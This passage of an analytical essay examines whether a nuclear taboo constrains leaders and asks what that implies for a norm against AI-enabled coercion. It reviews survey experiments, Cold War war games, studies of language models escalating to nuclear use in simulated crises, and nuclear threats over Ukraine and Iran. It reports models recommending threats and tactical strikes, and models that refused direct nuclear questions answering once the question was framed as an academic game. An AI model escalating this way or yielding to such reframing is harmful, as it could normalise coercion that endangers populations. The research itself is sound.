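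Vivid descriptions of the consequences seem to have a similar effect. Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells found in *Still Taboo?* (2021) that Americans became less willing to support a nuclear strike after reading about what it would do to people. Most scenarios give only the number of deaths and don't describe burns or radiation sickness. A president would be told more than that, but perhaps not much more if his advisers wanted him to approve the strike.

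Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein find in *Greater Goods* (2020) that people can support nuclear use for moral reasons, such as loyalty to their own group or a belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment. Researchers often overlook this, treating morality as a reason to refuse nuclear weapons and support for them as a sign that people are only calculating. The Iranian experiment gave Rathbun and Stein's finding some support. According to CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, the prospect of more civilian deaths seemed to make respondents more inclined to see the victims as complicit and the attack as retribution.

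This fits poorly with Tannenwald's theory, but it does not support the realists much either. If many people think it is right to punish an aggressor with a nuclear weapon, then moral feeling affects nuclear decisions but does not always favor restraint. A norm that depends on public morality would be weakest when the target is a country the public hates.

One could also object that Tannenwald's evidence concerns what officials felt able to propose, whereas in an experiment researchers tell people that the military has recommended a nuclear strike. A taboo that works by keeping the option out of discussion will not appear in such a survey, because the researcher has already raised the option. I think this is a fair objection to treating the results as a refutation of the taboo among leaders. It does less to support Tannenwald's claim that leaders who do not share the taboo still expect a public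 outcry. If about half the public would accept nuclear use to save soldiers, that outcry may be smaller than leaders fear.

### From survey answers to political pressure

Survey respondents know that nobody will die because of their answers. They have usually thought about the problem for a few minutes, and they are told to assume that the bomb will end the war. In a real crisis, nobody could promise that. Opposition politicians, allied governments and retired generals would dispute it on television, and voters would see pictures from the first city bombed within hours. In 1968, Johnson's advisers worried about what people would say after a leak, rather than about the average opinion of Americans who had just read a briefing.

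The public could also push a president toward using nuclear weapons. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, in War on the Rocks, treated the Iran results as a warning against expecting public opinion to restrain a belligerent president. If thousands of Americans were dying in a war, a president who refused to use a weapon that seemed decisive might have to justify that refusal to their families.

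Officials seem to pay attention to what the public wants. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and with American and British government employees. Participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear response to an Iranian chemical attack were significantly more likely to endorse one, and were also more likely to think their country would carry it out. The effect was less consistent in a scenario involving retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike, where it appeared among British government employees but not among American government employees or British parliamentarians.

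The difference makes some sense, because many officials would already have made up their minds about retaliation after a nuclear attack. First use against a country without nuclear weapons is a more open question, so public support can matter more, although a taboo is supposed to rule out such use. But these decisions were hypothetical too, and the participants read a summary of public opinion without facing the public.

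### Would the public punish coercion with AI?

Nobody appears to have directly tested what the public would think of a leader who used a decisive strategic advantage from advanced AI to demand that a rival give in. The nuclear experiments measure opinion about attacks, and almost none measure opinion about a leader who got what he wanted by threatening one. There is related evidence on autonomous weapons and on broken promises, but neither is close to this scenario.

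Michael Horowitz found in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) that American opposition to autonomous weapons depended heavily on circumstances. People were more supportive of developing them if they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. This resembles the nuclear results and suggests that general public unease about military AI would not be a reliable constraint in a war or an arms race.

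The research on promises begins with audience costs, the support a leader loses at home by saying one thing to a foreign country and doing another. Michael Tomz showed in a 2007 experiment that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to intervene and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. This disapproval makes threats more believable. A norm against AI coercion depends on people punishing the opposite inconsistency, in which a leader promises restraint and then uses force.

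In an experiment reported in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Jack Levy and colleagues found that a president who promised to stay out of a foreign conflict and then entered it lost support, but less than one who threatened to enter and then stayed out. How people treated new information explained part of the difference.

So a leader who broke a public promise not to coerce rivals would probably lose some public support, but perhaps not enough to deter him. The president in the experiment took his country into someone else's war, which gives voters a reason to object apart from the broken promise. A leader who used AI to win a concession without losing a soldier would have broken his promise but achieved a success. He could also say that new intelligence about the rival had changed the situation, which voters would find hard to check.

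I expect the public would tolerate AI coercion more than nuclear use, though this is a guess from related evidence. Survey respondents who opposed nuclear use mentioned dead civilians, escalation and the example it would set. These concerns may not trouble voters when a rival gives in to a country whose lead in AI is too large to close. The main reason people gave for supporting nuclear use was protecting soldiers, and AI coercion would offer the prospect of protecting all of them.

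The way advisers present the choice could make people even more tolerant. Advisers might offer a president a ground war, a nuclear strike and a cyberattack that would shut down a rival's electricity. Many people who would reject the cyberattack on its own might then accept it as the least bad of the three, as happened with the smaller bomb in the Iranian scenario.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Respondents could read about a president who uses a lead in AI to make a rival give up an alliance. Different versions would vary whether he had publicly promised not to do this, whether the rival gave in, whether anyone died, and whether the threat involved AI or ordinary bombers. If breaking the promise lowered his approval even when the threat worked and killed no one, that would be some evidence that voters could help enforce a norm against such coercion.

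## Officials and language models in simulated nuclear crises

War games resemble government decision-making more closely than surveys do. Players take the roles of political and military leaders, argue over what to do as a crisis unfolds, and explain their choices afterwards. During the Cold War, many players were officials who did similar work in real life. Armed forces now also consult large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and researchers have begun to put these models through simulated crises.

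### American officials, 1958–1972

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses the records of Cold War games to examine why American officials decided against nuclear attacks. The 26 games, held between 1958 and 1972, were against opponents with and without nuclear weapons. The players included McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson. They knew that nobody would die, but some found the games convincing. Thomas Schelling had designed several of the games a few months before the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the crisis, one Pentagon official remarked that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are".

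Pauly searched the players' statements for five reasons against using nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019) reports in *Article Review 120* that fear of retaliation came up in twelve games, doubts about the weapons' usefulness in nine, reputation in eight, ethics in three, and precedent in only one. The low count for precedent is surprising, given how much precedent matters to Sagan and to survey respondents.

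Ludvik concludes that if there was a taboo, most policymakers hardly shared it. He is less sure of the exact counts, because he finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appeared as the only reason in any game, so the records cannot show whether any of them would have been enough alone.

As with the JASON study, the fact that players rarely talked about morality is weak evidence about their morals. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of war games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, many of the players had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few were cavalier about nuclear war. They may well have argued about targets and retaliation because their profession argued in those terms.

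One game, DETEX, comes close to the test that is missing from the historical record. Its designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could. The players still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. This was a practical objection, but the game was built to remove practical objections, and the players kept looking for them, as people might if they did not want to use the weapons. Pauly classified the case as ambiguous.

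The officials were also much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Surveys of the public may therefore exaggerate how willing a president's advisers would be to use nuclear weapons.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had language models play the same roles. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. The game offered no nuclear options, so it could not show whether the models would observe a nuclear taboo.

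### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

In every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out attack on cities. Each option had a numerical value, but the models saw only its description. Limited nuclear use, meaning a tactical strike on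 a military target, had a value of 450, and all-out nuclear war had a value of 1,000.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. The models generally described tactical strikes as another way to apply pressure. In one game, Claude's stated reason for a limited strike was to show that "conventional defeat will not be accepted passively". All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

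Payne concludes that the models draw a line between tactical nuclear use and general nuclear war, whereas the human taboo forbids any use. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception because it tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid cities, though it never expressed horror at using the weapons.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when the scenario set a final turn. In games without one, it crossed the 450 mark 17 percent of the time and lost every game. In games with one, it always crossed the mark and won three-quarters of the games.

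Nuclear pressure seldom worked. The other side lowered its level of escalation after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even a symbolic one.

### What the 95 percent means

Reports soon described the 95 percent figure in different ways. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presented it as a finding about threats. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reported that the models had reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". In Payne's results, both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, and at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use in the same share. Both figures are shares of games, not decisions. A game could last 40 turns, and it counted toward the second figure if either side crossed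 the threshold even once.

Even the share of games counted as having a nuclear strike may be somewhat too high, because two of the steps above 450 are threats. One targets major cities and demands surrender, and the other gives a last warning. A model that jumped straight to either would have passed the 450 mark without firing anything. Claude wrote that one such threat stayed "below actual nuclear use". Payne notes three cases in which such threats came before any nuclear use.

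The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The step after a nuclear threat is a tactical strike, so one accident could turn a threat into an attack. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on LessWrong, counts 46 accidents and objects that the totals for each model include them without qualification. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. The model had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other.

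More seriously, the rules favoured escalation. The side that chose the higher step gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat against cities had its full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead civilians, lost allies or a ruined reputation. Of the three reasons that officials gave most often in Pauly's games, retaliation and usefulness therefore counted for less than they would in a real war, and reputation counted for almost nothing.

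Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the model read that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy struck. In another, it read that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but that a state facing annihilation had to consider every option. Most of the scenarios described backing down as a disaster, so it is not very surprising that no model made concessions.

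Still, these scenarios do not fully explain the escalation. Every game except GPT-5.2 against itself reached 450, including those whose scenarios set no deadline and did not urge a nuclear strike. The models' silence about ethics is also more significant than that of Pauly's officials, because the officials held back, while Payne's models said equally little and usually went ahead.

Payne had no human players, so it is unknown whether people would have done better under the same rules. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games produce data about language models and reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also offer a plausible reason why the models escalate. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy concerns threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear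 weapons so that deterrence will work. Officials tend to express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice on single decisions instead of having them compete. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or war. In these, the model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 responses.

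The results look very different from Payne's. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to the crisis scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers. Jensen and colleagues consider the low rate of recommended use consistent with the nuclear taboo and worry that the models' recommendations of threats could help make nuclear threats seem normal.

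The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis prompt matched only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option, such as a nuclear threat, in some runs and a non-nuclear one, such as sanctions or an airstrike, in others.

The models' advice depended heavily on which state they were advising. Averaged across models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea recommended nuclear threats or use, compared with 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. These differences may reflect nuclear doctrine rather than prejudice, since the models sometimes cited the doctrine of the state they were advising. A quarter of the explanations reviewed for China, for example, mentioned its no-first-use policy. But the differences suggest that the models were partly predicting what each government would do, whereas a taboo concerns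 what any government ought to do.

Wording had less effect than Payne's results with deadlines might suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and did not change significantly for the other five models.

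The study that found these low rates has its own weaknesses. The models faced no rival who responded, their position did not worsen from turn to turn, and they could not consult an ally or ask for more information. The study also had no human answers for comparison.

### Reasoning in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested a case in which retaliation was impossible. Two fictional countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource in a board game, and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The model advises Alpha in the last round. A nuclear launch destroys Beta and immediately wins Alpha the game. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and it doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

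In the first of three versions, Alpha was losing and could win only by launching. In the second the two sides were tied, and in the third Alpha was far ahead and could win by conventional means. Nine models each faced every version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table gives launch rates in English and Japanese for five of them.

| Model | Losing (English / Japanese) | Tied (English / Japanese) | Winning (English / Japanese) |
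|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The three Claude models were more restrained in Japanese, and so was Gemini Pro when Alpha was already winning. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Language seems to affect only models that already hesitate in English, and not all of those.

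A second experiment tested the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. Claude Sonnet received the version in which Alpha was winning and was told which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Changing only the language of the prompt had a much smaller effect. But adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, so the model was very sensitive to instructions that had nothing to do with Japan.

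Evidence that Japanese prompts bring in associations with Hiroshima is mixed. Touchent finds moral terms more often in Claude Sonnet's Japanese reasoning than in its English reasoning, but the Japanese name for Hiroshima appears only once in 8,646 records. French prompts reduced Sonnet's launches to zero in the same version, and its reasoning mostly cited disproportion. French also raised Gemini Pro's launch rate from 53 to 100 percent, so switching from English does not reliably produce restraint. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, which may have influenced the results for Claude models.

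Touchent used a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear strikes. Such a refusal resembles a true taboo in Paul's sense, but the models answered once Touchent described the decision as a move in an academic game.

### Whether AI advisers share the taboo

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of its games in Payne's study, and launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version and language Touchent tested. These figures measure different things, but they are hard to reconcile with a firm prohibition. The surveys showed that human opinion also shifts with the presentation. The officials in DETEX, however, resisted nuclear use in a game designed to tempt them, unlike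 most of the models in the two competitive games.

These results apply to particular model versions, and developers have since released newer ones. The results are a better guide to how much a model's restraint can vary than to what any current model would recommend.

AI Frontiers argues that the question is a distraction, because no leader would hand over a nuclear decision or blindly follow a machine's advice. The first claim is strong. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear powers have made some commitment to human control. But an adviser can influence a decision without making it. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists".

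If the taboo works partly by keeping nuclear weapons out of discussion, an AI system asked for a full list of options might reintroduce them. Jensen and colleagues provide a little evidence against this worry. When they let models reject the listed options and write their own, only one of 40 proposals included a nuclear element.

For a norm against AI coercion, it is more troubling that models readily recommend threats than that they launch nuclear weapons in board games. Models that avoid nuclear use but often suggest nuclear threats have roughly reproduced the existing taboo. Such a model could fully comply with that taboo and still advise officials to issue an ultimatum backed by a cyberweapon. None of these studies tested whether models would do this, and promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches do not cover such advice.

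Developers could try to write such a norm into a model specification, the document that sets out how a system is meant to behave. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned a reluctance to escalate from training on human ratings of its answers, and that it abandoned this reluctance when a deadline made restraint equivalent to defeat. He cannot prove this without access to OpenAI's training records. If he is right, a trained norm might be more reliable in a state with a decisive strategic advantage, because that state would not be facing defeat. This fits the Claude models fairly well, since in English they launched least often when Alpha was already winning, but it does not fit GPT-5.2, which destroyed Beta every time.

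## Nuclear threats over Ukraine and Iran, 2022–2026

The language models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark recommended nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, and governments also make such threats far more often than they use nuclear weapons. The nuclear taboo covers only use. Since February 2022, Russia and the United States have each gone to war against a country without nuclear weapons and made threats that many people took to be nuclear, though neither has used a nuclear weapon. The best recent evidence on whether states will restrain threats as well as use is how much the two countries gained from these threats and how other governments reacted.

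### Russia's warnings in 2022

In 1994 Russia promised not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, which in return gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. On 3 January 2022 Russia joined the United States, China, Britain and France in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and seven weeks later it invaded Ukraine.

In his speech on the morning of the invasion, Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto what he called a special regime of combat duty. American officials saw little change in what those forces were doing and kept their own alert level where it was. The Pentagon postponed a routine missile test so that Moscow would not misread it.

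These early warnings were mostly deterrence, meant to keep NATO out of the war. The September warnings are harder to classify. Ukraine had just routed Russian troops in the Kharkiv region, and Putin was about to annex four Ukrainian provinces, none of which his army fully controlled. On 21 September he said that Russia would use all the means at its disposal if anyone threatened its territorial integrity, and that this was not a bluff. At the annexation ceremony nine days later, he said that the Americans had set a precedent at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

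Putin claimed that the four provinces were now Russian, which in his view made the Ukrainian soldiers already there invaders. His promise to defend Russian territory had therefore become a demand that Ukraine hand over about 15 percent of its land, though it still sounded like deterrence. Any rule that allows deterrent threats but forbids compellent ones has this weakness, because a government can declare a new status quo and then claim to be defending it.

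### The alarm that autumn

On 6 October 2022, President Biden told Democratic donors that the world had not been so close to Armageddon since the Cuban Missile Crisis. The *New York Times* later reported that American intelligence had learned that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, apparently without Putin. According to Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), intelligence analysts put the chance of nuclear use at about 50 percent if Ukraine encircled the Russian troops around Kherson. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that the risk had been genuine. Outsiders can't check these estimates, and officials who believe they averted a disaster have some reason to remember it as likely.

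The United States answered with threats of its own. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, publicly warned of catastrophic consequences for Russia and said the government had spelled them out in private. In November Burns met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to repeat the warning.

Russia's partners objected too. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told his Russian counterpart on 26 October that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. On 4 November Xi Jinping told the German chancellor in Beijing that the international community should oppose both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them. Later that month the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, declared at their summit in Bali that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible".

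Putin had already begun to back away from his September language. On 27 October he said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. Two weeks later his troops left the city of Kherson, the capital of a province he had annexed at the end of September, and he did not use a nuclear weapon to hold the city.

This was a harder test of restraint than the Gulf War, because Russia was losing and had a large stock of tactical weapons. But the taboo was not the only possible reason for Russia's restraint. Putin also had to consider how the United States would respond, and Ukraine's dispersed troops made poor nuclear targets. The messages from Beijing and Delhi best fit T. V. Paul's tradition of non-use. China and India were buying the oil that Europe no longer wanted, so Russia had a lot to lose from their disapproval. But neither country punished Russia for the threats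 it had already made, and both kept buying its oil.

### What the threats won

E-International Relations describes Moscow's threats as calibrated to deter NATO from getting involved and to freeze Russia's territorial gains. The threats were more successful at deterring NATO than at freezing those gains.

NATO sent no troops to fight and did not try to close Ukrainian airspace to Russian aircraft. However, Biden had ruled out sending American troops in December 2021, before Putin made any nuclear threats over Ukraine. Russia's arsenal would probably have kept NATO out even if Putin had never mentioned it.

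The threats may have delayed Western weapons for Ukraine. The United States supplied rocket launchers in June 2022 but withheld the longer-range ATACMS missiles until the autumn of 2023, and it did not let Ukraine fire them deep into Russia until November 2024. Western governments also argued at length before sending tanks and F-16 fighters. Officials often mentioned the danger of escalation in these debates, but they also worried about their own stocks and the time needed to train Ukrainian crews, so nobody can say how much of the delay Russia's nuclear threats caused.

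The threats failed as compellence. Ukraine neither surrendered nor gave up its claim to the annexed provinces. It struck Russian bases in Crimea and sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Finland and Sweden joined NATO, and Ukraine eventually received nearly every weapon that Moscow had warned against supplying.

Russia then loosened its conditions for using nuclear weapons. Its 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack endangered the state's very existence. The version Putin approved on 19 November 2024 allows one if the attack poses a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. It treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. It also lists reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border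 as a possible ground for nuclear use.

Putin signed the new doctrine two days after news broke that Biden would allow ATACMS missile strikes inside Russia, which made the timing pointed. Ukraine fired several ATACMS at the Bryansk region the day he signed. Russia replied on 21 November by firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro without a nuclear warhead. It notified Washington through a nuclear risk channel about half an hour before the launch. The new doctrine gave Russian officials more occasions to threaten nuclear use, and the ATACMS strikes immediately provided one, but Putin responded with a non-nuclear strike.

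### "A whole civilization will die tonight"

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and Trump gave it until 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April to reopen the strait. *Trump's dire warning to Iran* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump posted that morning, "A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again." He added that he did not want this to happen but that it probably would.

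Trump's threat was compellence in its plainest form, because it came with a demand and a deadline. It is less clear what he was threatening to do. He had already talked of bombing Iran's bridges and power plants, and his vice president, JD Vance, said the same day that Washington had further "tools in our toolkit". For *Cyber, nuclear, invasion?*, Dunlop (2026) asked specialists which options remained. Daniel Schneiderman of the University of Pennsylvania's Washington centre thought the government had hardly limited itself in what it was using, apart from nuclear weapons. He still considered a nuclear strike highly unlikely and called it "the ultimate Rubicon to cross". Etienne Marcuz, a French analyst, suggested cyberattacks as one possibility. The White House insisted that "literally nothing" Vance had said implied nuclear weapons.

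The Arms Control Association's *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026) made the case for reading Trump's threat as nuclear, on the grounds that no other American weapon could destroy a civilisation in a day. This is true if his words are taken literally, but Trump seldom chooses words for their technical accuracy, and ordinary bombs could destroy the targets he had named. James Baker's warning to Iraq in 1991 had been similarly ambiguous, but Baker was trying to prevent a chemical attack, whereas Trump wanted Iran to change what it was already doing.

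Trump's statement drew broad condemnation before it was clear which weapons he meant. Pope Leo XIV criticised it, and Qatar called for restraint. Senator Ron Johnson, normally a firm supporter of Trump, said he was "hoping and praying" that it was bluster. The Arms Control Association argued that the choice of weapons made no difference, because no leader of a nuclear power may threaten to end a civilisation. Iranian officials called on young people to form human chains around power plants and bridges.

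There was no attack that evening. Trump instead announced a two-week ceasefire and said that the two sides had agreed on almost everything (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall*). He had demanded free passage through the strait, but Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, offered safe passage only in coordination with Iran's armed forces. Talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April ended without a deal. Iran kept seizing ships that ignored its terms, and the US Navy blockaded Iranian shipping.

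On 23 April a reporter asked Trump whether he would use a nuclear weapon against Iran. He said no and added, "A nuclear weapon should never be allowed to be used by anybody."

The post of 7 April produced at most a ceasefire and a conditional promise. It may not have produced even those, because Iran had by then endured more than five weeks of bombing and had its own reasons to want a pause. The war was still disrupting oil shipments through the strait in November, according to The Asian Age's *Trump, Xi, Putin Agree on 'Peace Declaration'*.

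### Bending or holding

One can read the episode as a success for the taboo. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in the explanations people feel obliged to give, and within hours the White House evidently felt obliged to deny a nuclear threat. In 1955, by contrast, Eisenhower wanted China to think he might use nuclear weapons like bullets. Trump's statement of 23 April applied to every country, including his own, and is about as sweeping as any a president has made on the subject. Marcuz also expected a nuclear strike to do enormous political damage, partly because it might lead Russia to carry out one in Ukraine.

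The other reading rests on the reasons Trump gave for not using nuclear weapons. In the same answer on 23 April, he said the United States had "decimated" Iran by conventional means. At the end of August he called the question stupid because Iran was already "totally defeated militarily" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*). In October he told an interviewer, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to" (Israel National News, *Trump rules out nuclear strike on Iran*). Someone who finds nuclear use unthinkable has no need to add that it is unnecessary. On this reading, the taboo did not stop Trump from leaving open the possibility of a nuclear strike on a country of 90 million people for most of a day.

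Both readings have some force, one about the use of nuclear weapons and the other about threats to use them. The taboo on use held, but the war hardly tested it, because the United States was winning without nuclear weapons, as it had in 1991. There was never a strong taboo on threats for the war to weaken. Even a formal promise was of little help to Iran. Since 2010 the United States has said that it will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations, so the United States could argue that the promise did not apply.

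The White House's denial also looks like an example of Tannenwald's permissive effect, since Trump could rule out nuclear weapons and still threaten to black out the whole country. Roytburg writes that attacks on the power plants and bridges would almost certainly have been war crimes, because hospitals and water treatment depend on the electricity. The same legal objection would apply to an AI-enabled cyberweapon.

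### Does nuclear blackmail work?

Two conspicuous failures, or near-failures, prove little by themselves. Political scientists have tried to answer the question with more cases, and in 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies in the same issue that seem to contradict each other.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as successful if the target gave in without a serious fight. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded about a fifth of the time, and those without them about a third. After controlling for conventional strength and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made compellence more likely to succeed.

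They argue that a compellent threat works best if the challenger could simply take what it wants, or could punish a refusal with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at both. They would ruin a disputed province, and the consequences for the challenger, including revulsion abroad and the risk that other countries will want nuclear weapons too, would be out of proportion to most disputes between states. The taboo on use therefore restrains threats indirectly, by making them harder to believe.

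The data may leave out cases in which a very powerful state got what it wanted without making a demand, in which case the recorded threats are the ones aimed at unusually stubborn targets. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but no statistical method can recover unrecorded concessions. Most of the recorded threats by nuclear states did not mention nuclear weapons, so the study measures the advantage of having them more than the effect of brandishing them. In their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Sechser and Fuhrmann examined the best-known nuclear crises individually and reached the same conclusion.

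Matthew Kroenig's article *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* covers crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. In his data, the side with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals 54 percent of the time, and the side with the smaller one 15 percent. Kroenig sees such a crisis as a contest in risk-taking, in which each side can raise the danger of a war neither wants until one of them backs down. The side that expects to suffer less in that war can accept slightly more risk.

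The two articles differ partly because Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear challengers with non-nuclear ones, and many of the targets had no nuclear weapons, while Kroenig compared the stronger with the weaker side in confrontations between nuclear powers. They also defined success differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann required the target to comply with a demand, whereas in Kroenig's data a state can win by getting its rival to leave things as they are, so some of his victories are cases of successful deterrence.

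His sample is also small. Its 52 entries cover only 26 confrontations, each counted once from each side. The United States is the stronger side in many of them, and its nuclear lead is hard to separate from its wealth, navy and allies. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no effect of nuclear superiority in their own data. Their evidence is more relevant to compellence, which matters most here.

But both findings could be right. A large arsenal may help a state stand its ground against a nuclear rival while doing little to make anyone give something up. Russia's experience since 2022 looks much like this, as NATO kept its troops out of the war and Ukraine refused to yield.

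Nuclear threats tend to fail because the weapon is so destructive and so damaging to the state that uses it. AI coercion will not necessarily fail for the same reasons. A state far ahead in AI might be able to switch off a rival's electricity for an afternoon, or seize a disputed island with machines and lose no soldiers. It would then meet both of Sechser and Fuhrmann's conditions for effective compellence. Kroenig's argument also suggests that such coercion could work, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage would run little risk. Nuclear blackmail may have a poor record more because the weapon is poorly suited to coercion than because anybody had scruples.

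Even so, targets can resist for reasons unrelated to the weapon. Iran did not simply give in to the threat against its power plants. Schneiderman expected bombing them to harm civilians and have minimal effect on the war. A government that fears for its survival may accept a blackout, whether caused by bombers or software, rather than a humiliating surrender.

### A treaty that bans threats

One international agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, forbids nuclear threats outright. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it has been in force since 22 January 2021. In Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the treaty prohibits developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling or using nuclear weapons, "and, of course, a threat of use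 as well".

The treaty does not define a threat. At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the member states condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit", whatever the circumstances. They did not name Russia. A ban on implicit threats would be nearly impossible to apply to a country that kept its arsenal, because the arsenal is itself a standing threat. The treaty avoids this problem by also banning possession, so members have no nuclear weapons to threaten with. States could copy this solution for advanced AI only if they were willing to give up the technology.

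The treaty's members include Austria, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa and Kazakhstan. On 30 November 2026, the president of the General Assembly put the count at 75 parties and another 26 states that had signed but not ratified, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The 75 parties are more than a third of the world's states, about the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to begin spreading quickly. But none of the nine nuclear powers and no member of NATO has joined, and these are the states that Finnemore and Sikkink would call critical.

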